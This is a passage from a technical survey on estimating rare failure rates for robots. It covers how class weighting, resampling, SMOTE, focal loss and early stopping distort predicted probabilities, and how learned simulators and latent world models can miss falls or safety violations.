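The proof covers logistic regression on independent observations, and Wang only conjectured that the conclusion holds more widely. *Scale-invariant Optimal Sampling for Rare-events Data with Sparse Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to models whose log-odds are a smooth nonlinear function of the parameters, and the variance was again of the order of one over the number of events. The theory applies only if the number of parameters that matter grows slowly enough relative to the number of events. A neural network with hundreds of thousands of weights and 200 falls may not meet that condition. There is little reason to expect networks to do better, and King and Zeng expected models with more parameters to suffer more.

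Independence is a bigger problem for robot logs, because consecutive steps resemble each other. Suppose the robot gets a cost of 1 whenever its torso is too low, and the log contains ten episodes in which it crouches for 50 steps. That makes 500 positive steps, but the robot only started crouching ten times. If the positive steps within an episode have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ of them, in groups of $m$, are worth about

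$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones when estimating an average. With $\rho = 0.9$, the 500 steps are worth about 11.

Each fall supplies only one positive step, so the 200 falls don't have this problem within episodes, but they may still share a cause. If 150 of them happened on one afternoon when an ankle bolt was loose, the log is closer to having 51 independent failures than 200, and the predictor will mostly have learned the signs of a loose bolt. Resampling whole episodes (or whole days), refitting the predictor each time and comparing the results shows how much the predictions depend on a few failures.

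### How training flattens a narrow peak of risk

A neural network can represent a sharp rise in risk that a simple logistic model can't. Whether the network learns that rise from a log with few failures depends on the training method.

The deep wobble can show this with only two parameters. Let $b$ be a background hazard that applies at every step, and let $d$ be an extra hazard that applies only at a wobble, where $w_t = 1$. Training minimises the mean squared error over the $N = 950{,}000$ steps:

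$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t (b + d\,w_t - y_t)^2$$

The best values are $b = 0$ and $d = 0.8$. Start both at zero and use gradient descent on the whole log with a learning rate of 0.1. Since $b$ affects every step, it adjusts within a few dozen updates to whatever makes the average right. But $d$ affects only 250 of the 950,000 terms, so each update closes only a tiny fraction of its distance from 0.8:

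$$2 \times 0.1 \times \frac{250}{950{,}000} \approx 0.00005$$

After 13,000 updates, $d$ has reached about 0.4, and $b$ is about 0.0001 to make up the total. This is the predictor from the table above, which estimated a 24% fall rate for a policy that falls in 40% of its episodes. $d$ would take about 83,000 updates to reach 0.79.

Many people avoid overfitting by stopping training early, when the loss on held-out data no longer improves. Here that loss is very low even when the predictor has learned nothing about wobbles. Predicting the base rate everywhere gives a mean squared error of about 0.00021, compared with 0.00004 for the perfect predictor. A rule that stops when the loss improves by less than 0.001 would therefore stop before the predictor had learned anything about them.

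Regularisation has a similar effect even if training runs to the end. Adding a penalty $\lambda d^2$ to the loss changes the best value of $d$ to

$$d = 0.8 \times \frac{250/N}{250/N + \lambda}$$

A $\lambda$ of only 0.00026 can halve a parameter that matters only in rare states. The same penalty would hardly affect a parameter that mattered on half of the steps, so a setting that looks harmless for ordinary walking can remove most of the predicted risk in rare states.

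Squared error, like cross-entropy, is minimised by the true probability, but it rises less when the model misses the peak. Over the whole log, predicting the base rate at the 250 wobbles instead of 0.8 adds about 160 to the total squared error and about 1,570 to the total cross-entropy. A penalty of a given size therefore flattens the peak more easily under squared error. Learning is still slow with cross-entropy, because only one step in 3,800 is a wobble. If training uses random batches of 256 steps, only about one batch in 15 contains a wobble. Larger learning rates, or optimisers that scale up small gradients, can speed up learning.

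A real network also has no "deep wobble" input, so it must learn the dangerous combination of lean and speed. If it can't separate the wobble from the nine steps before it, it may give all ten a hazard of 0.08. The predicted total over the log is still 200 falls, because $2{,}500 \times 0.08 = 200$. But a simulated robot gets through ten such steps with probability $0.92^{10}$, or 43%, whereas the true chance of surviving the wobble is 20%. The estimated fall rate is then too low even for the behaviour policy, at about 7% instead of 10%.

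Early stopping can also break the balance property, because it ends training before the derivative with respect to the output constant reaches zero. *Bias regularization in neural network models for general insurance pricing* gives this as the reason networks can price individual policies well but still get the total wrong. *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* reports that networks and boosted decision trees generally underestimate total claims significantly, even on their training data. This evidence comes from insurance, and the error may go the other way elsewhere. For example, a network that initially gives every step a 50% chance of failure would predict far too many failures if training stopped very early.

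The usual fix is to rescale the predictions. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) multiplies each prediction by a factor that makes their average match the observed one, then averages ten networks trained from different random starts. If the robot's predicted hazards added up to 160, multiplying them all by 1.25 would restore the total of 200. But this would also raise the predicted hazard of ordinary strides by a quarter, so a peak that was too flat compared with its surroundings would remain so.

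### A log with no failures

Some logs contain no failures. In logistic regression, no finite intercept then minimizes the cross-entropy, because lowering the intercept always improves the fit, and the predicted hazard moves towards zero everywhere. A log without failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate, but not a prediction of zero.

If each episode fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ episodes all go well is $(1-p)^n$. Failure rates that would make a clean log very unlikely can be ruled out. Taking "very unlikely" to mean less than 5%, the largest rate that remains satisfies

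$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 2,000 clean episodes, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. A robot that averaged three falls per 2,000 episodes would still have about a 5% chance of producing 2,000 clean ones. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean episodes. The same calculation can set an upper limit on the miss rate of a predictor that caught every failure in a test.

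The episodes have to be independent and genuinely clean, so any that an operator cut short can't be counted among them.

The limit also applies only to the behaviour policy. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 clean episodes included a deep wobble and the robot recovered every time. The exact formula with $n = 20$ allows a hazard of up to 14% at a deep wobble. A target policy that wobbles deeply in half of its episodes could then fall in up to 7% of them, more than 40 times the limit for the behaviour policy. If the log contains no deep wobbles, it puts no limit on the hazard at one, and the same target policy could fall in up to half of its episodes.

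## Reweighting and resampling rare failures

When a log contains few failures, programmers usually make each one count for more during training. They give failures extra weight in the loss, repeat them in the training data, delete safe steps, or create artificial failures by blending real ones. These methods add no information, because the robot's log still has only 200 falls. They can help a predictor learn from those falls sooner, but they also change its predicted probabilities, often by a large factor.

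### How a weight changes the odds

The weighted cross-entropy multiplies the term for each failure by a number $w$:

$$L = -\sum_t \left[\, w\, y_t \log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t) \,\right]$$

Take all the steps that look alike to the predictor, and suppose that a fraction $q$ of them are failures. The predictor gives them all the same probability $p$, so their average loss is $-[\,wq\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,]$. The derivative with respect to $p$ is zero when

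$$\frac{wq}{p} = \frac{1-q}{1-p} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{p}{1-p} = w\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The weight therefore multiplies the odds of failure by $w$. If the true risk is 1% and $w$ is 100, the true odds are 1 to 99, the fitted odds are 100 to 99, and the predicted risk is about 50%. Subtracting $\log w$ from the predicted log-odds recovers the true log-odds. In this example, they drop from 0.01 to −4.60, which corresponds to a risk of 1%. Squared error gives the same result.

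Repeating each failure $w$ times has the same effect on average, and so does filling the training batches with extra failures. If training instead keeps each safe step with probability $r$, a group of similar steps has $q$ failures for every $r(1-q)$ safe steps that remain, so

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{r}\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Keeping only one in every 100 safe steps multiplies the odds of failure in the training data by 100, as does giving each failure a weight of 100. If $r$ is the fraction of safe steps kept, adding $\log r$, which is negative, to the model's predicted log-odds recovers the original odds.

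Many software libraries have a "balanced" option that gives failures and safe steps equal total weight. For the robot's log, each fall would count about 4,750 times as much as a safe step, and a constant-hazard predictor trained this way would predict a 50% chance of a fall at every step.

Much smaller weights can also ruin an estimate for a whole episode. When hazards are small, a weight of $w$ makes the predicted chance of surviving the episode roughly the true chance raised to the power $w$. The robot survives 90% of its episodes, so with a weight of 10 the predicted survival rate is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, and the predicted fall rate is 65% instead of 10%. The hazards have to be corrected at every step, before the simulator combines them. Correcting only the final 65%, by dividing its odds by 10, would give 16%, which is still too high.

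Reweighting distorts the predicted fall rate less if all the risk comes from deep wobbles. A weight of 10 raises the predicted hazard in those wobbles from 80% to 98%, but the fall rate the model predicts only rises from 10% to 12%.

Subtracting $\log w$ works only if the predictor can fit the true odds. In logistic regression with the right inputs, weighting changes only the intercept. If the model is too simple, weighting also changes the slopes, which subtracting a constant cannot correct.

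Deleting safe steps at random can also remove the near misses. Balancing the robot's log this way would keep 200 of the 949,800 safe steps, with about a 1% chance that any of the 50 recovered wobbles is among them. Without any recovered wobbles, the fitted hazard at a deep wobble is 100%, and no finite correction can bring it back to 80%. If we delete only ordinary strides and weight each remaining one by $1/r$, the odds need no correction.

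### Focal loss and SMOTE

Focal loss, which comes from object detection in images, reduces the loss on steps that the predictor already gets right:

$$L = -\sum_t \left[\, (1-p_t)^{\gamma}\, y_t \log p_t + p_t^{\gamma}\,(1-y_t)\log(1-p_t) \,\right]$$

A common choice for $\gamma$ is 2. A safe step with a predicted risk of 1% then keeps one ten-thousandth of its usual loss, while a fall with the same predicted risk keeps 98%. This prevents the hundreds of thousands of ordinary strides from outweighing the falls in the total loss.

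It also pulls predictions towards 50%. Setting the derivative to zero as before, with $\gamma = 2$, gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\dfrac{p^2}{1-p} - 2p\log(1-p)}{\dfrac{(1-p)^2}{p} - 2(1-p)\log p}$$

A true risk of 1% becomes a reported 15%, and a true risk of 80% becomes 63%. The reported risk is too high for ordinary strides and too low for deep wobbles, so subtracting a constant can't correct both errors, but entering the reported $p$ into the formula gives the true odds, provided that training has fully fitted the loss.

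SMOTE, short for Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, creates new failures. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, describe the rule. It takes a recorded failure $x_i$, picks one of the five most similar failures $x_j$ at random, and puts a new failure at a random point on the line between them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad \lambda \sim U(0,1)$$

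Suppose again that half of the robot's falls start from a forward lean and half from a backward lean. With 200 falls, a fall's five nearest neighbours will usually lean the same way it does. With six falls, three in each direction, each fall's five neighbours are the other five falls, and three of those lean the opposite way. About 60% of the new "falls" would then lie between a forward and a backward lean, and some would show a robot standing upright. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tipping the Balance* that SMOTE can also create impossible combinations of measurements in medical records. For a robot, the halfway point between two leg positions might put a foot below the floor.

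SMOTE also affects the odds differently from a weight. Write $f_1(x)$ for how often state $x$ occurs among the failures and $f_0(x)$ for how often it occurs among the safe steps. Then

$$\text{odds of failure at } x = \frac{\text{number of failures}}{\text{number of safe steps}} \times \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

Weighting, copying and random deletion change only the first factor, which is the same for every state. SMOTE also changes $f_1(x)$, by an amount that depends on the state.

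### Weights in learned simulators

As and colleagues' algorithm, LAMBDA, trains simulated robots to navigate from camera images while keeping their cost under a limit. The agent meets fewer unsafe states as it improves, so its stored experience becomes increasingly unbalanced. To compensate, LAMBDA gives unsafe steps a higher weight in the cost classifier's loss. The paper's table of settings does not list the weight, and none of its ablations (experiments that take out one component) removes the weighting, so we can't tell how much it helped.

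An inflated cost also does little harm in LAMBDA, which already uses the highest cost estimate from five versions of its learned model because the aim is a cautious policy. Its policies finished with average real costs of 9 to 23 per episode, under the limit of 25. Using the highest estimate would have been a mistake if the aim had been to predict those costs.

Huang and colleagues tested different weights on unsafe steps in SafeDreamer. The robot had to reach a series of goals while avoiding obstacles. Training lasted 1 million steps on an easier version of the task and 2 million on a harder version with more obstacles. The policy's cost fell at different speeds with different weights. They conclude only that a higher weight "might aid" in reducing the cost, and suggest that it helps the cost model learn faster from unbalanced data. They found similar results on the harder version and recommend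 tuning the weight for each environment.

They measured the policy's cost, not the accuracy of the cost predictor. A higher weight may have made the predictions more accurate or only higher, and either could produce a safer policy.

SafeDreamer has another weight, which scales the whole cost loss relative to the image and reward losses. Huang and colleagues set it to 1. Changing this weight would affect how much information about costs the latent state retains, but it would not shift the odds, because it multiplies the terms for safe and unsafe steps equally.

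Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, weight whole episodes. Their simulator learns a grid game in which the player has to deliver a message and avoid an enemy, and a short text says which character is which. Wins are rare early in training, and losses become rare later. They sort the episodes into classes by total reward, and multiply the reward and continuation losses of each episode by

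$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{n_c}}$$

where $N$ is the number of stored episodes and $n_c$ the number in the same class. In the robot's log, episodes with a fall would get a weight of 3.2 and the others 1.05, a ratio of 3. Without the square root the ratio would be 9.

No single constant removes this weighting. If the 50 recovered wobbles come from episodes that ended upright, the odds of a fall at a deep wobble triple, and the hazard goes from 80% to 92%. But if a stumble happens only in episodes that end in a fall, all the steps at that stumble have the same weight, and the odds of a fall there don't change. Subtracting $\log 3$ from the log-odds everywhere would make the stumble look too safe. Nguyen and Lee also train more often on recent experience and on experience that the model predicts badly, which distorts the proportions by changing amounts.

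All three methods use their predictions to improve a policy, which may only require ranking the options correctly. A weight multiplies all the odds by the same number, which preserves the ranking of single steps but can change the ranking of policies. Suppose one policy takes a single step with a 30% hazard in each episode, and another takes 100 steps with a 0.2% hazard each. Their true failure rates are 30% and 18%, but with a weight of 20 they appear to be 90% and 98%, so the safer policy looks more dangerous. Comparing target policies therefore also requires restoring the odds, even if nobody needs the exact failure rates.

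### Tests on medical and other tabular data

Andersen and colleagues measured how much rebalancing distorts probabilities in practice. They retrained clinical risk models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, changing only the balance of the training data. They made the two groups equal in size by undersampling (deleting patients without the event), oversampling (copying patients with it) or SMOTE, and tested the models on patients in the original proportions.

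Rebalancing barely changed how well the models ranked patients. The usual measure is the ROC-AUC, the chance that a random patient with the event gets a higher score than a random patient without it. The median change in ROC-AUC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. For one model of low blood sugar in intensive care, undersampling raised the ROC-AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, but it also raised the mean squared error of the probabilities from 0.016 to 0.118.

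The effect on the probabilities themselves was much larger. Andersen and colleagues report a calibration intercept, which is zero when the predicted risks are right overall and negative when they are too high. According to the derivation above, balancing the classes should move it to minus the logarithm of the original imbalance. The table compares that value with the intercepts they found for four of the models.

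| Prediction and model | Expected intercept | Original data | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, boosted trees | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

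Undersampling shifted the predictions of all four models, including the neural network, by about the expected amount. Oversampling and SMOTE did the same for logistic regression, but they shifted the intensive-care model's predictions far less than expected. This is probably because flexible trees can isolate the copied patients in small groups, so the copies have little effect on other patients' predicted risks. After oversampling or SMOTE, subtracting the full $\log w$ from that model's log-odds would make its predicted risks much too low.

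One model, which predicts cardiovascular death, had an intercept of −3.30 without any resampling. About 3% of the patients died of cardiovascular causes, so this intercept is close to what balancing would produce. The original training code may have used a balanced setting, although Andersen and colleagues don't say so. Checking for such a setting is worthwhile before trusting any predictor's probabilities.

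Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested random forests and boosted trees on five public datasets. Mean calibration error (roughly the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies) was 0.052 for the original data, 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with oversampling and 0.186 with undersampling. The worst result came from a dataset with 34 positives and an imbalance of 70 to 1, where undersampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395.

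Liu attributes that jump mainly to the small training set of about 50 rows that undersampling left, citing a control experiment in which a balanced random sample of the same size gave almost the same error, 0.397. But both samples were balanced, so the control can't separate the effect of having few rows from that of changing the class proportions. A model that learned only the class proportions from balanced data would predict 50% for everyone, giving an error of about 0.49 on this dataset. The changed proportions alone could therefore explain the result.

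Class weights barely affected calibration in these tests, with an average error of 0.058, and Liu recommends them to people who need probabilities. The weights had little effect because the random forests grew each tree until its final groups contained only one class, and a group made up entirely of positives gives a probability of 100% whatever the weight. The result is therefore consistent with the derivation, which applies in full to logistic regression because that method averages over many similar cases. Liu's recommendation would be bad advice for logistic regression. A neural network may fall anywhere between the two, depending on how closely it memorises individual failures.

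Recalibration, which adjusts the predictions using held-out data, corrected most of the error that SMOTE introduced, reducing the average error from 0.061 to 0.021 or 0.025, depending on the method. Liu did not recalibrate the undersampled models, so the claim that one recalibration step corrects the error from either SMOTE or undersampling goes beyond the evidence. Liu also did not test recalibrated models trained on the original data, which might have done even better.

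The analytic correction, which is equivalent to subtracting $\log w$, failed on boosted trees trained with SMOTE. It raised the average error from 0.090 to 0.096, and the error on one dataset from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu hypothesizes that this happened because SMOTE changes where the failures lie as well as how many there are. The type of model probably matters too. In the coronary disease example, SMOTE shifted the logistic regression's predictions by almost exactly the expected amount, so the same correction would have restored the overall level of risk.

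Andersen and colleagues cite earlier simulations with similar results. In a 2022 study by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, rebalancing made logistic regression strongly overestimate the risk of the rare outcome without ranking cases any better. In 2025, Carriero and colleagues found that models trained without rebalancing were calibrated as well as or better than rebalanced models across several algorithms. Standard recalibration did not fully correct the rebalanced models in those simulations, a less encouraging result than Liu reports.

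Intharah and colleagues help explain why rebalancing is still so popular. They collected 1,511 published comparisons between SMOTE and other methods. When a paper proposed a new method, that method beat SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons with a clear winner. But independent studies found that such gains shrink with stronger models and well-chosen alarm thresholds, and that resampling damages calibration. Intharah and colleagues also estimate that 37% of applications resample the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test data. Copies or blends of the same failure can then end up in both parts, which inflates the test results. The robot's log has to be split before any resampling, and the split should keep whole episodes together.

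A weighted predictor that raises an alarm at 50% is often equivalent to an unweighted one with a lower threshold. With a weight of $w$, a reported 50% corresponds to a true risk of $1/(1+w)$. If $w$ is 99, the alarm goes off at a true risk of 1%, as it would for an unweighted predictor with a 1% threshold. Andersen and colleagues recommend changing the threshold instead of weighting because this leaves the probabilities intact.

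### When a network learns too slowly

Most of these tests used models that can learn from a rare class without special help, which a neural network trained in small updates may fail to do. In the two-parameter example from the previous section, the extra hazard at a deep wobble took about 13,000 updates to get halfway to its correct value. Giving falls a weight of 100 speeds up learning about 80-fold, so the extra hazard gets halfway to its new final value in fewer than 200 updates. Raising the learning rate 80-fold instead would make the background hazard, which affects every step, swing back and forth by growing amounts.

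At the end of training, the weighted predictor outputs a hazard of 99.75% at a deep wobble, which the correction converts back to 80%. If training stops when the output is 99%, the corrected hazard is only 50%. With a weight of 10, the final output is 97.6%, and falling short by the same 0.75 percentage points would give 75% after correction. Learning with this weight is about eight times as fast as without one. A small weight is therefore safer than a balanced one, as long as it is large enough to make the network learn.

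Large weights also make training less stable. Most random batches contain no falls, so a large weight produces many small updates and an occasional huge one. Putting a few falls in every batch has the same average effect on the odds but spreads the falls' influence more evenly across updates.

There is little direct evidence that weighting helps learned simulators. Nguyen and Lee introduced their weighting after noticing that the simulator was slow to learn from rare episodes, and Huang and colleagues suspect a similar effect, but neither group reports whether the predicted probabilities improved.

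The results on tabular data can't settle the question either. Intharah and colleagues limit their conclusions to such data. Liu tested imbalances only up to 70 to 1, compared with 4,750 to 1 in the robot's log. Rebalancing didn't improve how well the neural network that Andersen and colleagues retrained ranked patients, but about 14% of the people in its data had diabetes, so it had plenty of cases to learn from. The distortion of the odds is more likely to carry over to the robot's log, because the derivation doesn't depend on the kind of data.

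For the robot, it makes sense to train one predictor without weights and another with a small weight, correct the second for its weight, and compare them on held-out episodes. The predicted hazards on these episodes should add up to roughly the number of falls, both over all steps and over the steps with a deep lean. If the unweighted predictor passes both checks, there is no reason to use a weight.

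## How a learned model loses failures in its simulated episodes

A predictor can pass both of those checks and still miss falls inside a simulator, because the held-out steps come from the log while the steps of a rollout come from the dynamics model. Suppose the target policy would topple the robot after a deep wobble. A rollout will miss this fall unless the dynamics model generates the wobble and what follows it, the latent state contains signs of the danger, the predictor detects them, and a stopping rule uses the predicted probability to end the episode.

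### What a missing share of the hazard does over 500 steps

Take a policy with a true hazard of 0.001 at every step. Its chance of a fall within 500 steps is $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or 39%. If the simulator loses part of the hazard, the predicted chance drops:

| Share of the hazard that remains | Hazard per step | Predicted chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.001 | 39% |
| Half | 0.0005 | 22% |
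| A tenth | 0.0001 | 5% |

Failure probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001 per step are almost impossible to tell apart by looking at single steps, but over an episode, a robot with the higher probability falls in two out of five walks, while one with the lower probability falls in one out of 20.

Losses at different stages multiply, so three errors that don't look serious individually can together remove most of the hazard. If the dynamics model generates 70% of the dangerous states, the predictor assigns them 70% of their true risk, and the stopping rule acts on 70% of that, only 34% of the hazard remains. The predicted chance of a fall is then 16%.

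Losing failures causes the largest relative error for fairly safe policies. With a true hazard of 0.01, the robot falls in 99% of episodes, and a simulator that loses half the hazard still predicts 92%. For a robot that falls in 10% of its episodes, the same loss roughly halves the prediction. Such a simulator can still rule out terrible policies, but it underestimates the risk of the policies somebody might want to run.

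### Falls that the dynamics model does not generate

Many dynamics models predict a mean and standard deviation for each part of the next state, then draw from a normal distribution. This works badly when there are two very different possible next states. Suppose a stumble leads to a fall one time in ten. One step later, the torso is at 35 centimetres if the robot fell and at 60 centimetres if it didn't, so the mean height is 57.5 centimetres and the standard deviation is 7.5. A normal distribution with these values has only 1% of its probability below the 40-centimetre threshold, so the simulated risk of a fall is 1% instead of 10%, even if the simulator applies the correct rule for a fall. If it used the mean height without a random draw, the robot would never fall.

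Averaging several networks can cause the same problem. Gao and colleagues combine the predicted states of ten networks, called branches, in a weighted average. If two equally weighted branches predicted torso heights of 30 and 70 centimetres, the combined prediction would centre on 50 centimetres, which is not a fall. Most of their trained models gave nearly all the weight to between one and three branches, which limits the effect. A simulator can avoid the problem by choosing one network at random at each step, so that some rollouts contain the fall.

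Park and Lee (2024) choose networks at random in this way in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning*. Their method, LEQ, trains a policy on short rollouts from a learned simulator. For the simulated robots Hopper and Walker2d, they supplied the environments' true termination rules, so the simulator didn't have to learn what counts as a fall. Performance still often rose during training and then suddenly dropped to zero. They attribute this mainly to the dynamics models, which sometimes predicted that the robot would keep walking forward when it should have fallen. The termination rules couldn't detect these falls because the simulated states didn't contain them.

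LEQ is deliberately pessimistic, but that doesn't solve this problem. Instead of the average return of the rollouts, it estimates a lower expectile, the value $y$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,|\tau - \mathbb{1}(y > x)|\,(y-x)^2\,\right]$$

where $x$ is the return of a rollout and $\tau$ is below 0.5. With $\tau = 0.1$, returns below the estimate count nine times as much as returns above it. If 90% of rollouts return 1 and the 10% with a fall return 0, the average is 0.9 but the expectile is 0.5. If none of the rollouts contains a fall, both are 1. Pessimism of this kind magnifies the failures that the simulator generates, and adds nothing when it generates none.

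Another common safeguard is to train several dynamics models and distrust any prediction on which they disagree. This would fail in a case Park and Lee report from AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze. In the medium-sized mazes, some positions are very close together but separated by a wall. All of the learned models predicted that the robot could pass through the wall, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. Park and Lee suggest using better models or more of them, but more models trained on the same log may repeat the error.

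When models disagree, an evaluator can treat the outcome as unknown, like an episode that an operator cut short. If 50 of 1,000 rollouts end in a fall, 850 stay upright and 100 enter states on which the models disagree, the estimated fall rate is between 5% and 15%. This range is still too optimistic if the models agree on a wrong prediction.

Short rollouts give errors fewer steps to build up. On AntMaze, Park and Lee got the best total score, 470.4, with 10-step rollouts, compared with 404.8 for 5 steps and 371.0 for 15. They could use short rollouts because a separate network estimated the reward beyond the last simulated step. Simulating a 500-step walk directly takes all 500 steps, whereas a 10-step rollout from a logged state stays close to what the behaviour policy did.

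### When the programmer supplies the termination rule

Park and Lee followed earlier offline methods in assuming that the true termination rule is known, and they list this as a limitation. The assumption is convenient in a benchmark because the rule is part of the environment's code. Online methods usually learn the rule. If an online agent's predictor misses a kind of fall, the agent is likely to fall that way and record new examples, whereas training on a fixed log adds none.

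They also measured how much the assumption helped on AntMaze, which has eight datasets. Each is scored by the percentage of attempts in which the robot reaches its goal, so the highest possible total is 800. When they replaced the true rule with a small neural network trained on the log, the total fell from 461.8 to 232.6. Most of the drop came from the four "diverse" datasets, where the total fell from 233.2 to 66.8. On the other four, it fell from 228.6 to 165.8. Park and Lee explain that the diverse datasets contain few terminations because the robot was walking to randomly selected goals during data collection.

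These numbers show how much worse a method can perform when it has to learn a rare ending from a log, but an AntMaze episode ends when the robot reaches its goal, not when it crashes. Errors in predicting this ending therefore affect planning differently from missed crashes. The robot gets a reward of −1 per step until it arrives, so a missed termination makes a successful route look endless, while a false termination creates an imaginary goal where the penalties stop. Park and Lee don't separate these two errors. Even their "true" rule was approximate, because the goal moves a little each time the environment restarts and they used a circle around its average position.

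When the termination rule is supplied, a method can score well on Hopper without learning to recognise a fall. Anyone who then applies the method to a robot whose only input is camera images has to train a termination predictor from whatever falls are in the log, and the Hopper score doesn't indicate how well that predictor will work.

Where the rule is known and the simulated heights are realistic, using it is still better than training a network on 200 falls.

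### Predictions about states that never occur

A flawed dynamics model can generate states that are impossible in the real environment. In *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, Talvitie (2018) examined how such states affect predicted rewards. His example is a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at targets. The player loses 1 point for each shot and gains 10 for an ordinary hit or 20 for a bullseye. The picture of the explosion shows which kind of hit it was.

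The dynamics model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous image. If the patch is too small to include the bullet below a target, the model produces a malformed explosion. A reward rule that is perfect in the real game recognizes only proper explosions, so it awards nothing. Malformed explosions never appear in the real game, so real data can't show how many points they should earn. For planning, the best reward is the 20 points that the same shot would have earned in the real game.

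A walking robot could have the same problem. Suppose the dynamics model generates a state in which the robot's legs are folded underneath it and its torso is at 43 centimetres. Real robots with folded legs are always on the floor, with their torsos at 30 centimetres. The 40-centimetre rule classifies the simulated robot as upright. A predictor trained on real states might classify it either way, since its training data contains no similar example.

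Talvitie's analysis compares two ways of bounding the error in a predicted total. With costs in place of rewards, let $s_t$ be the real state at step $t$ and $z_t$ the simulated one after the same actions from the same start. Let $c$ be the true cost, at most $M$, and $\hat{c}$ the predicted cost. The usual bound adds the cost predictor's error on real states to a term for the dynamics model:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\,|c(s_t,a_t)-\hat{c}(s_t,a_t)| \;+\; 2M\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,P(z_{t+1}\ne s_{t+1})$$

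The last probability is the chance that the model, starting from its own state $z_t$, fails to produce the real next state. The bound assumes the largest possible cost error for every wrong state. Over 20 steps with $M = 1$, no discounting and a 1% chance of a wrong state at each step, this term alone is 0.38. For a robot with continuous measurements, the bound is useless because a simulated joint angle is almost never exactly right.

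Talvitie's own bound compares the costs directly:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\,|c(s_t,a_t)-\hat{c}(z_t,a_t)|$$

The proof pairs each real state with a simulated state reached by the same actions. The difference between the two expected costs at step $t$ is then the average cost difference over these pairs, so its absolute value is at most the average absolute difference. Talvitie also proves that this bound is never larger than the usual one. The bound can be zero even when every simulated state is wrong, if each one receives the same cost as its real counterpart.

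The bound can be large even when the estimate is good. If the simulated robot falls five steps later than the real one, each has fallen once, but the bound counts two errors. The proof also assumes that the real environment is deterministic and that the policy chooses actions without using the current state. A walking robot's policy does use the current state, so the result can guide training but doesn't guarantee that a safety estimate is accurate.

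Talvitie's remedy, which he calls hallucinated training, follows from the bound. It runs the real environment and the model in parallel with the same actions, then labels each simulated state with the reward that the real environment gave at that step. The reward predictor learns to predict 20 points for a malformed explosion because a real bullseye happened at the same step.

He tested it in three versions of the game, with 50 trials in each. In the version with patches that were too small, one algorithm trained its dynamics model on simulated states as well as real ones to slow the growth of errors. This algorithm failed with the perfect reward rule and did poorly with a reward predictor trained only on real states. With a reward predictor that had hallucinated training, it did about as well as planning with a perfect dynamics model. Learned reward predictors also beat the perfect rule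 in the other two versions, including one where the patches were large enough for a perfect dynamics model to exist.

These experiments required parallel runs in the real environment, which an evaluator with only a log can't do. The closest substitute is to start the dynamics model at a logged state, feed it the logged actions and label the simulated states with the logged outcomes. This works only over short stretches, because the log has no labels after a fall and the logged actions were reactions to the real robot's state. If the real robot stumbled and threw a leg forward to recover, the same movement could topple a simulated robot that hadn't stumbled. The toppled robot would still get the logged label "safe", and the predictor would learn to ignore falls.

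### Danger signs missing from the latent state

Many simulators that work from camera images use an encoder, a network that compresses each image into a latent state. The failure classifier receives only this state. Training an encoder to reconstruct images or predict the next latent state doesn't specifically reward keeping a small detail that marks danger, and some dangers don't show up in an image at all.

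*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested this with a robot arm doing two kitchen tasks. It distinguishes an estimation gap, where the observations don't reveal whether a violation is happening now, from a prediction gap, where the observations reveal a violation only once it has happened.

In the task with an estimation gap, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep it below 72°C. A thermal camera supplied the labels. Kim and colleagues trained one model on colour images and another on colour and thermal images, and gave each a safety filter, a program that overrides the robot's planned action when it predicts a failure. In 20 trials, the filter that used thermal images always lifted the pan in time, while the filter that used only colour images failed in 85% of them.

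They also measured how much each kind of image reveals about the label. They trained a simple linear classifier on the encoder's output and compared its cross-entropy with $H(Y)$, the cross-entropy of always predicting the base rate:

$$\text{share of uncertainty removed} = 1 - \frac{\text{cross-entropy of the classifier}}{H(Y)}$$

For the wax, colour images removed 22% of the uncertainty and thermal images removed 80%. The difference looked much smaller when measured by accuracy, 87% versus 97%, because most examples were safe. The 22% is a lower bound, since a more flexible classifier might have found more information in the same latent states.

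A simulator that loses a danger sign can also predict failures that don't happen. In a separate test on held-out recordings, Kim and colleagues gave the models three steps of real observations and had them predict the next 16. The colour model raised false alarms in 15% of the wax cases, compared with 0.4% for the model that also used thermal images. Both missed about a fifth of the real violations. The colour model predicted overheating even in a recording where the robot was lifting the pan off the heat.

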